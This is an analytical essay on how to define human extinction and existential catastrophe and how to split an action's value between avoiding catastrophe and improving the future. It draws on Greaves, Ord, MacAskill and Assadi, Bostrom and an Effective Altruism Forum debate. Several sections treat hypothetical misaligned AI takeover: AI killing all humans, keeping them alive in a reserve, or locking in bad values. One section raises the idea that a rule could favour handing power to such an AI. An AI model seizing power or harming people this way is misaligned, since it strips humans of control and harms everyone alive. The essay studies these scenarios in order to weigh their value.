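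Our descendants might evolve into a new species, or AI systems might replace us. Greaves argues that this would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors are also intelligent and sentient. She therefore drops the reference to a particular species.

Greaves settles on a definition that refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. If it referred instead to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", people would count as extinct even if they had left the Earth and were living equally well elsewhere. If it didn't mention the Earth at all, our dying out wouldn't count as extinction as long as a distant alien civilisation survived.

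The requirement of intelligence can affect what counts as extinction even without AI. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a "Stupid Virus" that spreads worldwide and removes people's ability to reason. Billions of people might survive, but they could no longer use complex language, make art or do science. The human species would still exist, yet on a literal reading of Greaves's definition this would be extinction. Finneron-Burns suspects many people would agree that humanity had not survived.

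The sentience requirement matters more for AI. Bostrom's definition of humanity mentions only intelligence, so machines that feel nothing could count as survivors. Greaves's definition also requires sentience, which rules them out, but she points out that such machines might create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind. If those beings were no more intelligent than dogs, life that is both intelligent and sentient would be extinct, although the future might be excellent.

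Greaves says that, more fundamentally, we want large numbers of beings to have high welfare throughout the long future. This is a standard of value rather than survival. If we keep adjusting the definition of extinction until it includes only the bad cases, we end up with something close to a definition of existential catastrophe.

Ord's definition of humanity instead emphasizes moral agency. It includes any new moral agents we create, because humans are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons. A machine might conceivably be a moral agent without feeling anything, and a happy animal might feel a great deal without being one.

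### Three versions of AI takeover

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. It isn't necessary, they argue, because a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could take power and create a future of almost no value while conserving *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. Nor is it sufficient, since an AI civilisation that replaced us might be very valuable.

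The table compares these two versions of takeover with one in which AI kills everyone and founds a worthless civilisation.

| Does it count as... | AI keeps humans alive in a nearly worthless future | AI kills all humans and founds a worthless civilisation | AI kills all humans and founds a valuable civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total extinction? | No | No | No |
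| Extinction of intelligent, sentient life? | No | Yes, if none of the AIs are sentient | No, if the AIs are sentient |
| Existential catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the middle column includes both human extinction and existential catastrophe. None of the three cases is total extinction, because the AI systems survive. A takeover would cause total extinction only if the AI also destroyed itself, or broke down after killing us.

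The last row assumes that the valuable civilisation is about as good as the future we would otherwise have expected. If it were only moderately good, the answer would depend on the threshold and baseline, as in the example with six futures. A "no" in that row doesn't make the takeover acceptable, because the AI would have murdered everyone alive even if the long-term future kept most of its value.

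In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill discusses AI takeover under the lock-in of values, separately from extinction. He argues that a takeover affects which civilisation continues, rather than whether one does. All three versions of takeover therefore count as trajectory changes. This includes the two catastrophic ones as well as the valuable one, because he uses the term broadly enough to cover near-total losses of value.

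A takeover could also be worse than total extinction. One commenter on *Announcing*, the Effective Altruism Forum's introduction to its debate week, thought there was about a 50% chance that aliens could settle most of the space within our reach if life on Earth disappeared. The commenter expected the aliens' preferences to be closer to ours than a misaligned AI's, and so preferred the destruction of all life on Earth to a takeover.

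Suppose that a human future is worth 50, the aliens' use of the same space is worth 40, and the AI's is worth 5. After total extinction, there is a 50% chance that the aliens arrive, so the expected value is 20, a loss of 30. An AI takeover leaves a value of 5, a loss of 45. On Greaves's formula, the takeover is one and a half times as bad as extinction, even though it leaves intelligent life on Earth and might leave humans alive.

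### A vote on "our" extinction

The Forum's debate week, from 17 to 23 March 2025, showed how much confusion the choice of group can cause. Members rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, for any extra effort, "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

A footnote defined "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. The organisers explained that most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish and matter morally. Another footnote limited the second option to ways of improving the future other than reducing extinction risk. With both footnotes applied, most work on preventing AI takeover fell on the "value" side, even when its aim was to stop AI from killing everyone.

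Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, collected the voters' explanations. William Kiely thought that the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, since AI could kill every biological human this century without causing "extinction". He ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly with the statement.

Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and disagreed with the statement. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but that reducing it was almost entirely a way to improve futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies. Another member asked whether he had read the scale backwards. Cotton-Barratt said he hadn't, but that he expected people to count the death of all humans as extinction anyway.

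Kiely and Cotton-Barratt could therefore have agreed completely about the danger from AI and still voted on opposite sides. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing, but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had said "existential" instead of "extinction" and "thrive" instead of "survive".

Other voters misread the statement. In the *Discussion Thread*, one said they had misinterpreted it at first and found the answer much less clear after noticing how much the two kinds of work overlap. Another preferred work on extinction partly because of Ord's one-in-six estimate, which is for existential risk and so includes catastrophes that people survive.

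Estimates of total extinction also varied widely. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written symposium organised for the debate by Tremlett (2025), Fin Moorhouse put the chance this century at much less than 1%. He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. Greg Colbourn put it at about 90% if there were no enforced global ban on developing superintelligent AI. He expected AI to destroy all biological life, and thought the AI systems left behind probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally.

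This gap comes partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to kill us and partly from the definition of extinction. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a takeover that kills everyone and leaves only unconscious machines, and a separate 1% chance to a disaster that leaves no intelligent life of any kind. Their estimate of the risk of total extinction is 1% if the machines count as survivors and 31% if they don't.

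MacAskill suggested asking about the point of no return instead. He put the probability at perhaps 1% to 5% that something kills humans and most other mammals this century and no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the most important case, because it could kill every human while leaving most other life unharmed. Whether that would also be total extinction depends on what evolves over the following millions of years. Mogensen doubted that another species would develop anything like human technology and culture. If he is right, the end of humanity would be the end of intelligent life on Earth.

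### The attempted repair

Under the footnote, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed all humans and went on to live good lives. The organisers noticed this odd result before the vote, and in an edit to *Announcing* they said they would treat it as "a feature not a bug". People who thought such a future both bad and likely could vote to improve the value of the future.

At the symposium, Tremlett said the definition should probably mention sentience or moral value, because one of the main extinction scenarios was a world with many unconscious AI systems and no humans. Replying to Kiely the next day, Tremlett suggested changing the footnote so that AI replacing humans would count as extinction if the AI was not conscious or morally valuable, but not if there were morally valuable digital minds.

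Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to make a moral judgement to decide whether extinction had happened. People who don't believe in objective moral truths might never agree on the answer. He also asked about a mostly worthless AI system with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts. If any moral value is enough, a single contented program could prevent the end of humanity from counting as extinction, and if not, we need a threshold again.

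The change would have brought the statement closer to what many voters cared about, but it would have lost the main advantage of "extinction", which is that people with different values can usually agree on whether it has happened. *Best of*, the Forum's weekly round-up, presents the final vote. However, we can't infer from the overall result how many voters prioritized preventing human extinction, because people like Kiely and Cotton-Barratt were answering different questions.

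### Four aims instead of two

MacAskill proposed replacing the two sides of the debate with four aims, and acknowledged that the list wasn't complete:

- **A future at all:** making sure that some intelligent life from Earth survives.
- **Better human futures:** improving the futures that humans control.
- **Better AI futures:** improving the futures that AI controls.
- **More human futures:** making it more likely that humans are in control.

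This division depends on who is in control as well as who survives. If AI rules the world and keeps humans alive the way we keep pandas, the future is AI-controlled, just as it would be if the AI had killed them. Preventing a takeover therefore belongs under "more human futures" in both cases. "Better AI futures" covers work that was easy to overlook in the original debate. At the symposium, MacAskill gave the example of trying to make a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future than it otherwise would, even if it kills us all. He thought almost nobody was interested in this.

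The importance of human control depends on how good AI-controlled futures would be. Suppose there is a 98% chance of a future at all, and that if there is one, humans have an 80% chance of controlling it. Suppose also that a human-controlled future is worth 50. The table shows how much expected value we would add by raising each probability by one percentage point.

| Change | If AI-controlled futures are worth 0 | If AI-controlled futures are worth 50 |
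|---|---|---|
| Chance of a future at all rises from 98% to 99% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance of human control rises from 80% to 81% | 0.49 | 0 |

If AI-controlled futures are worthless, increasing the chance of human control does slightly more good than preventing total extinction, because AI would control some of the futures in which we avoid extinction. If AI-controlled futures would be as good as human-controlled ones, increasing the chance of human control adds nothing to the value of the long-term future. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to work on preventing takeover.

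MacAskill expected more interesting disagreement about which of the four aims should come first than about whether preventing total extinction should come before the rest. Cotton-Barratt suggested pairing a future at all with more human futures, and better human futures with better AI futures, then voting between the pairs. This would group preventing AI takeover with preventing total extinction, as Kiely and many others expected, without requiring anyone to decide whether machines are conscious.

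Someone replying to MacAskill pointed out that a realistic project often affects several of the four aims. For example, better methods for controlling AI could prevent a takeover, but they could also help a dictator keep power, which would make human futures worse. The same person still recommended asking which aim to plan around, even if the best plans serve more than one.

### A rule that protects only survival

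The choice of group also affects what we should do if survival is the only thing we can influence in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi discuss persistence scepticism, the view that the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade, including those of wars, dictatorships and changes in values.

*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that persistence scepticism supports Max-PS, the rule that we should maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives, rather than Maxipok, Bostrom's broader rule about avoiding existential catastrophe. Many existential catastrophes leave a civilisation in place, and a persistence sceptic has to expect their effects to fade too.

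Max-PS would not recommend work on AI alignment, which MacAskill and Assadi describe as Ord's highest priority. Alignment aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we want them to have. Even if a misaligned AI killed every human, it would carry on a civilisation that humans had started, so the rule would give us no reason to stop it.

The rule could even favour a takeover. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* asked whether we could prevent the extinction of intelligent life by creating a misaligned AI that locked in bad values. Suppose civilisation has a 2% chance of dying out, and handing the world to a very robust misaligned AI would reduce this to 1%. Under Max-PS, we should hand over the world, whatever the AI would do to us.

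A persistence sceptic could accept this by arguing that the AI's values would also change over time, so its civilisation would eventually be about as good as ours would have been. This is hard to believe, because AI systems that copy themselves could check their goals against backups and so keep the same values indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence scepticism partly for this reason, so they don't recommend Max-PS.

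Someone could also keep the rule and deny that unconscious machines would be a continuation of human civilisation. Preventing an unconscious AI from replacing us would then count as protecting survival. But this is the same move as Tremlett's repair, and it gives no reason to prevent a takeover by conscious AI systems whose lives are miserable, since they would survive.

### Human survival for its own sake

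On the argument so far, humans could be replaced without loss by anything that would make the future equally good. The philosopher Johann Frick disagrees. As Finneron-Burns explains, he holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. If so, the end of humanity would be a loss even if something equally happy took our place.

This kind of value doesn't depend on how many people there are. Frick points out that we can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more of it, as we do with the Great Sphinx of Giza. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace those that die. We would need enough new people to keep humanity going, but not the vast populations that make extinction so important on a total utilitarian view.

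Frick also says that we have reason to ensure that humanity "survives in a flourishing state", not merely that it continues. If AI keeps a few thousand people alive in a reserve, that may not count as flourishing.

The difficulty for this view is explaining why the survivors have to be human. Frick lists rational thought, complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history among the things that make humanity special. Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity consists of such capacities, it could continue without any humans. AI systems that had all these capacities, and remembered and valued our history, might then count as humanity's continuation. Someone who wants to exclude them has to value the human lineage itself, or our relationship to our own descendants, and not just what humans can do.

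Even if we don't give humanity final value, we can also object to being replaced. A takeover that kills everyone harms the billions of people alive at the time, however well the AI systems live afterwards. Many people also want their families, cultures or humanity as a whole to continue. A voter in the *Discussion Thread* thought this desire could give us a reason to ensure there are happy people in the future, but conceded that it wouldn't make preventing extinction astronomically important.

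Greaves's formula can accommodate these views. Suppose someone values the future at 100 and attributes 60 of that to the continued existence of flourishing humans. A takeover that replaces us with an otherwise equally good AI civilisation would lose 60% of the value. This is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is a 90% loss.

A person who cared only about human survival could replace Max-PS with a rule to maximise the probability that the human lineage survives. Alignment work would then matter again, to the extent that takeovers kill everyone. One commenter on *Announcing* guessed that about a third of takeovers might do so. The rule would give us no reason to resist the other two-thirds, even if humans spent the rest of their existence in a reserve.

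## How much of an action's value comes from avoiding catastrophe

Work to prevent an AI takeover could make human survival more likely, improve the futures in which people survive, or both. In the comments on *Announcing*, the debate week's organiser told voters to choose a side by asking whether most of the work's value came from avoiding extinction or from something else, such as more democratic control of the future. To follow this advice, voters needed a way to divide a single action's value between avoiding extinction and its other effects.

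### Catastrophe as one kind of trajectory change

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls preventing an existential catastrophe an "extreme example of a trajectory change", whereas some other writers contrast trajectory change with existential risk. By the world's trajectory, he means a rough summary of how the future will unfold. We can picture it as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and how well things are going overall.

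Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes from two other benefits of doing good. Proximate benefits are fairly immediate and predictable, such as the better life of a child whose blindness you cure. Speeding up development moves the world along the same trajectory faster. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mostly sped up development. But the US Constitution could easily have been different, and it is hard to amend, so writing it changed the world's trajectory.

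On this scheme, averting extinction, averting a permanent dictatorship and making a small lasting improvement in people's values are all trajectory changes. In his argument against maxipok, Beckstead estimates that humanity's expected future is at least 10 billion years long, so reducing extinction risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. He thinks we could speed up development by decades at best. The comparison favours reducing existential risk over speeding up development, but it doesn't show that reducing existential risk is better than other trajectory changes. Preventing a catastrophe would do more good than making the whole future a thousandth better, but the small improvement might be much easier to achieve.

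Beckstead also shows that an action can get most of its value from a benefit it wasn't aimed at. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If faster development took us through this dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, and so made war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. That would add 100 expected years of civilisation, compared with the one year gained by speeding up development. Beckstead calls the calculation speculative and accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years, but he argues that the net effect on existential risk is unlikely to be zero.

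### Ord's four ways to change the curve

Ord considers four simple ways to change his curve of humanity's value over time. An advancement moves the rest of the curve earlier, and a speed-up compresses it horizontally. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, while an enhancement multiplies its height by a fixed factor.

In the formulas below, v<sub>0</sub> is humanity's value per year now, v̄ is its average value per year from now on, v<sub>τ</sub> is its value per year at the end, and τ is the number of years left. The examples are invented and assume a future of a million years, with v<sub>0</sub> = 1, v̄ = 10 and v<sub>τ</sub> = 12, so the whole future is worth 10 million.

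| Change | Approximate value added | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | (v<sub>τ</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>) × d | Everything happens a year earlier | 11 |
| Speed-up by a factor s | (v<sub>τ</sub> − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × τ | Progress is 1% faster | 20,000 |
| Gain of g per year | g × τ | Every year is better by 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor e | (e − 1) × v̄ × τ | Every year is 1% better | 100,000 |

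The formulas for advancements and speed-ups assume that something outside our control, such as the Sun burning out, fixes the date when humanity ends. If humanity instead dies out because of a technology it develops, faster progress could bring that date forward. In the example, the advancement would then reduce value by 1, because humanity would skip a year at today's level and gain nothing at the end. The speed-up would reduce value by about 99,000.

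Ord treats averting extinction separately from the four changes. He assumes that an existential catastrophe in our time, whether or not it kills everyone, would leave a future worth almost nothing, and he represents preventing one as a higher probability that the rest of the curve happens, rather than as a longer curve. Raising the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. Making every year 1.25% better would have the same effect, so Ord describes reducing existential risk as "almost identical" to an enhancement.

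Ord sees a practical difference between enhancing the future and preventing existential catastrophe. An improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If we improve people's health in a way that someone else would have managed a century later, we have helped for only a century. Existential catastrophes are by definition irreversible, or nearly so, which makes it easier for prevention to have a lasting effect. But prevention doesn't automatically have one, because someone else might have averted the same catastrophe. Ord also accepts that some improvements could count as enhancements, for example if we improve humanity's values before they become locked in.

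Other writers use "trajectory change" more narrowly, so the same achievement can have several names. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill uses it to mean raising the average value of the future, and calls extending the future's duration "ensuring civilisational survival". *Past and future trajectory changes* restricts the term to improvements made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe.

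| Scheme | Averting extinction | Averting a permanent, nearly worthless dictatorship | Making a good future 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | Trajectory change | Trajectory change | Trajectory change |
| Ord | Existential risk reduction | Existential risk reduction | Enhancement |
| MacAskill | Civilisational survival | Trajectory change | Trajectory change |
| *Past and future trajectory changes* | Existential risk reduction | Existential risk reduction | Trajectory change |

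### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into a part that comes from making catastrophe less likely and a part that comes from improving the future if there is no catastrophe. They use the following symbols:

- x is the action we are assessing.
- b is the action we compare it with, in which we waste the time or money we could have spent on x.
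- P<sub>x</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do x or b.
- K<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future if we do x or b and there is no existential catastrophe.

To keep things simple, they assume that the future is worth zero on average if there is an existential catastrophe, whatever we do. The expected value of the future is then P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> if we do x, and P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub> if we do b. The value of doing x is the difference:

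P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>

Subtracting P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>b</sub> and adding it back doesn't change the total, but it lets us rearrange the expression as

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The first term, the action's existential impact, is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value that a future without catastrophe would have had anyway. The second term, the trajectory impact, is the change in that value multiplied by the new probability of avoiding catastrophe.

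An action can have both kinds of impact, and one can be positive while the other is negative. If a future without catastrophe is worth 100, a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation 5% worse has an existential impact of 1 and a trajectory impact of −5.

When an action greatly changes both the probability of avoiding catastrophe and the value of a future without one, the split between existential and trajectory impact is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an action raises the probability from 50% to 100% and the value from 50 to 100. Expected value rises from 25 to 100, a gain of 75. Under MacAskill and Assadi's formula, 25 of this is existential impact and 50 is trajectory impact. But we could equally multiply the extra probability by the new value, 100, rather than the old one. Existential impact would then be 50 and trajectory impact 25. The difference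 of 25 is a shared part of the gain that exists only because the action did both things, and it counts as trajectory impact under their formula. For most actions the changes are small and this shared part is negligible.

### When catastrophes are not all worth the same

The assumption that catastrophic futures are worth zero matters more. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the zero is arbitrary but say it doesn't affect their overall argument. It fits their use of "existential catastrophe", which *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, describes as making the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". Ord makes the same approximation. He thinks a future could keep at most about a tenth of its value and still count as an existential catastrophe. If it kept a tenth, reducing the risk would be worth 10% less than his formula gives.

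Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar model, which multiplies the probability of avoiding catastrophe this century by the expected value of the future if we do. In the six-futures example, where expected value is about 40.1, the model is a close approximation if catastrophe means a value of 5 or less. There is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the futures that avoid it are worth 49.4 on average, which gives 39.5. If catastrophe means any value below 50, mediocre survival counts as catastrophe too. The chance of avoiding it is then 40%, and the futures that do are worth 68.75 on average, which gives only 27.5 because the model leaves out the value of mediocre futures.

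The same problem affects the value of actions. Suppose better political institutions move five percentage points of probability from mediocre survival, worth 30, to the good future, worth 60. Expected value rises by 1.5 (5% of the difference between 60 and 30), however we define catastrophe.

If a catastrophe is any future with a value of 5 or less, MacAskill and Assadi's formula gives the right answer. The probability of avoiding catastrophe stays at 80%, so existential impact is zero. The average value of the futures without catastrophe rises by 1.875, from 49.375 to 51.25. Multiplying that increase by 80% gives a trajectory impact of 1.5, which is the entire gain.

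Now suppose that a catastrophe is any future worth less than 50. The action raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 40% to 45%. Without the action, the futures that avoid it are worth 68.75 on average, so existential impact is 5% of 68.75, or about 3.44. The action lowers that average to 67.78, because the added probability goes to the good future, which is worth less than 68.75. Trajectory impact is therefore about −0.44. The two terms add up to 3.0, which is twice the true gain because the formula gives no value to the futures the action replaced, which were worth 30.

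MacAskill and Assadi avoid this mistake because they reserve "existential catastrophe" for futures about as bad as extinction. But anyone who combines their formula with a broader definition will make it.

### Adding the value within catastrophe

We can correct the formula by including the value of catastrophic futures. Let L<sub>x</sub> and L<sub>b</sub> be the expected values of the future if we do x or b and there is an existential catastrophe. The expected value of doing x is then P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> + (1 − P<sub>x</sub>)L<sub>x</sub>, and likewise for b. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging as before gives three terms:

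(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)(K<sub>b</sub> − L<sub>b</sub>) + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>) + (1 − P<sub>x</sub>)(L<sub>x</sub> − L<sub>b</sub>)

Existential impact now depends on how much better a future without catastrophe is than one with it. Trajectory impact is the same as before. The new term measures how much the action changes the value of catastrophic futures.

With the line at 50, the catastrophic futures are worth about 20.97 on average before the action. Existential impact is 5% of the difference between 68.75 and 20.97, or about 2.39, and trajectory impact is still −0.44. The action also lowers the average value of catastrophic futures to 20.15, because it makes mediocre survival, the best of them, less likely. The chance of catastrophe after the action is 55%, so the third term is about −0.45. The three terms add up to 1.5, as they should.

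Measuring every future's value from 20.97 instead of from zero would correct the original formula's figure for existential impact, but not its total. The total would be 1.95, because the formula would still ignore the change within catastrophe.

The action did no harm, despite the negative terms, because it only moved probability from a mediocre future to a good one and made no future worse. Both averages fell because the mediocre future was the best of the catastrophic ones and the good future was the worst of the others. Similarly, if the best student in a weak class moves to a strong class and becomes its worst student, both class averages fall, although no student is doing worse.

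If we moved the line up to 70, only the near-best future would avoid catastrophe, and the whole action would take place within catastrophe.

| Catastrophe means a value of | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Change within catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Below 50 | 2.39 | −0.44 | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| Below 70 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Moving the line changes how much of an action's value we attribute to avoiding catastrophe, but not its total value. This is harmless if we choose between actions by their total value, but it is a problem for a rule such as maxipok, which is based only on the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose we could instead move two percentage points of probability from the dictatorship, worth 5, to the good future, worth 60. This would add 1.1 in expected value, less than the 1.5 from better institutions. If catastrophe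 means a value of 5 or less, maxipok favours preventing the dictatorship, because this raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe by two points, while better institutions don't raise it at all. If catastrophe means any value below 50, maxipok favours better institutions, because they raise that probability by five points, while preventing the dictatorship still raises it by two.

The classification of work against AI takeover also depends on the definition of catastrophe. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover, worth 1, to the good future would add 0.59 in expected value. If only total extinction counts as a catastrophe, as in the debate week, all of this gain is trajectory impact. If human extinction also counts, about 0.44 is existential impact and 0.16 is trajectory impact, with a tiny loss within catastrophe. Some trajectory impact remains because the good future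 is better than the average future in which humans survive.

### Making catastrophes less bad

The third term also covers work that is neither "existential risk reduction" nor "trajectory change" in the narrow sense. Some actions make catastrophes less bad without changing their probability or improving the futures that avoid them. MacAskill's "better AI futures" is an example, if we count AI takeover as an existential catastrophe. Preventing a dictatorship from becoming a regime of mass torture is another.

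In the earlier variant of the six futures, such a regime had a 1% chance and a value of −200. Ensuring that an ordinary dictatorship, worth 5, arose instead would raise expected value by 2.05, more than better institutions would. But the two-term formula gives this action no value, because it changes neither the probability of avoiding catastrophe nor the value of any future without one. This happens even if we reserve "catastrophe" for futures at least about as bad as extinction. That definition excludes fairly good futures, such as mediocre survival, but the remaining catastrophes still aren't equally bad.

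Smaller improvements can also matter. In the original six-futures example, AI takeover has an 8% chance, so making the world after a takeover worth 4 instead of 1 would add 0.24 to the expected value. Cutting the chance of takeover by half a percentage point, and spreading that probability over the other futures in proportion to their current chances, would add about as much. Which is the better use of effort depends on how hard each would be, and some of the work to improve the world after a takeover might also improve futures in which humans keep control.

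If catastrophe means a value of 5 or less, further improving the AI's world from 4 to 6 would stop it counting as a catastrophe. The probability of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 80% to 88%, giving an existential impact of about 3.6. But the average value of futures without catastrophe would fall, because they would now include one worth only 6. Trajectory impact would therefore be about −3.5, and the action would add only 0.16 in total.

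## Whether possible futures fall into two groups

A small improvement can stop an AI civilisation from counting as a catastrophe only if the civilisation's value was already close to the line. The usefulness of maxipok depends on whether possible futures fall into two groups, one above the line and one below it, with few or none close to it.

### Maxipok and its condition

Maxipok is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom bases the rule on how much a catastrophe would destroy. He takes 10<sup>16</sup> as a conservative estimate of the number of future lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation, far more than almost any ordinary good deed achieves.

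Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Because we can never completely rule out extinction, following maximin would mean doing whatever is best if extinction is coming. He says this implies that we should all start partying, which he finds tempting but implausible.

The enormous number of future lives also makes lasting improvements valuable, however. Making each of 10<sup>16</sup> lives better by one part in 100 million would also add as much value as 100 million lives. Bostrom's calculation shows that preventing catastrophe can do more good than ordinary charity, but we need a further argument to show that it does more good than trajectory change.

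MacAskill and Assadi point to a remark by Bostrom that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one excellent and the other terrible. Bostrom thought the concept would be less useful if many futures were about equally plausible and their values formed a continuous range.

They turn this remark into a precise claim, Dichotomy, about the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the distribution of this difference over possible futures is very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take. This means that the probability is concentrated around two peaks, one for futures of low or near-zero value and one for futures of high value, with little in between, and that nothing we do can change this.

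If Dichotomy were true, the line between existential catastrophe and trajectory change would match a real division among possible futures. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and there is a 20% chance that the future will be worth less than 3 and an 80% chance that it will be worth more than 97. Existential risk is then 20% whether an existential catastrophe is defined as destroying at least half of the best possible value or at least nine-tenths of it. If the probability were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100, existential risk would be 50% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

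If dichotomy were true, trajectory change could also achieve very little. In this example, it could raise the value of a good future from 97 to 100 at most.

Dichotomy looks doubtful at first, because if someone became the permanent dictator of the world, the value of the resulting society could apparently fall anywhere between the worst and the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still think the arguments for Dichotomy are interesting enough to need careful answers.

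### Whether surviving societies converge

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%, in which case few societies would end up in between.

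This could happen because people eventually work out what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards the same form. An immortal dictator is a counterexample to both. With no rivals, the dictator faces no evolutionary pressure. The dictator might also learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep the same goals. Even without a dictator, future people may understand evolutionary pressures well enough to cooperate in resisting them.

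A more promising version of the argument relies on wealth. Suppose that people care a lot about their own comfort and a little about doing good. Extra comfort matters less to them the more they have, but the importance they give to doing good doesn't diminish. Economists call such preferences quasilinear and write them as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what you spend on yourself, y is what you spend on doing good, f levels off and g rises in a roughly straight line. For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and let g(y) be y/1,000. The benefit of spending one more unit on yourself is about 1/x, which falls to 1/1,000 once you have spent 1,000 units. Someone with 1,000 units therefore spends everything on themselves, but someone with a million units spends 999,000 of them on doing good. If future people are extremely rich, even a faint concern for morality could decide how they use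 nearly all of their resources.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument only shows that most resources will go to aims that people never tire of, and some of those aims are selfish. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as other people collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive only needs more wealth than everyone else, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Moral aims can also be mistaken, and people who want to do good might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

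One commenter in the online discussion of the paper thought that even people with mistaken moral views might converge. If they all want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, they should pool their evidence and reach similar views about what that is. But someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows could share all their evidence and still disagree. The argument works only if most people in power want to do what is right rather than pursue a specific goal like these. Even then, they might all converge on the same mistake, which would produce a cluster of similar futures, but perhaps one far below the best possible value.

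### Whether value has an upper limit

A near-best future might be easy to achieve because there is a limit to how good a future can be. Suppose the value of the world is tanh(W), where W is everyone's total well-being. This function rises steeply from zero and levels off towards 1. A total of 3 gives 99.5% of the maximum value, so a world with a million times as much well-being would be only about 0.5% better. If nearly every surviving civilisation reached a total of 3, nearly all of them would be close to the best possible, however much they differed in other ways.

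This view has some intuitive support, since the common-sense utopia seems to have a large share of the value of the best possible future. It also avoids a well-known problem with expected value. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each head. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected value and sets no limit on value should pay any price to play. If value has a limit, no prize can be good enough to justify paying any price.

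But Dichotomy holds only if the limit falls within a fairly narrow range. The limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, and high enough that we are not already close. If past and present lives already added up to 3, even a perfect future would add less than 0.5%, and we would have much less reason to prioritise the far future.

The total also includes people we can't affect, such as members of ancient societies and alien civilisations. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that these people's well-being should affect what we ought to do today. Counting it would also make the clusters disappear if there is a huge amount of well-being elsewhere. Humanity could then add only a small part of the total, and a short section of a smooth curve is almost straight, so a human future with twice as much well-being would add about twice as much value, as it would if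 there were no limit. Human futures would again spread out over a wide range.

Very bad futures raise a further difficulty, because a hell ten times larger could plausibly be ten times worse. MacAskill and Assadi test this intuition by imagining that the future will be a hell, but that we could create a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times larger. People who would create it only if the chance of a painless end were above 90% can't think that badness soon levels off as a hell grows.

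If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, bad futures could have any value from just below zero to far below it. We would have no reason to expect them to cluster, and the best we could do might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible. A commenter doubted that the far future could contain many lives worse than death, unless someone created suffering as a threat, because people could choose to end such lives. The commenter assumed that the victims would be free to die, but the uploaded woman in the television story is not.

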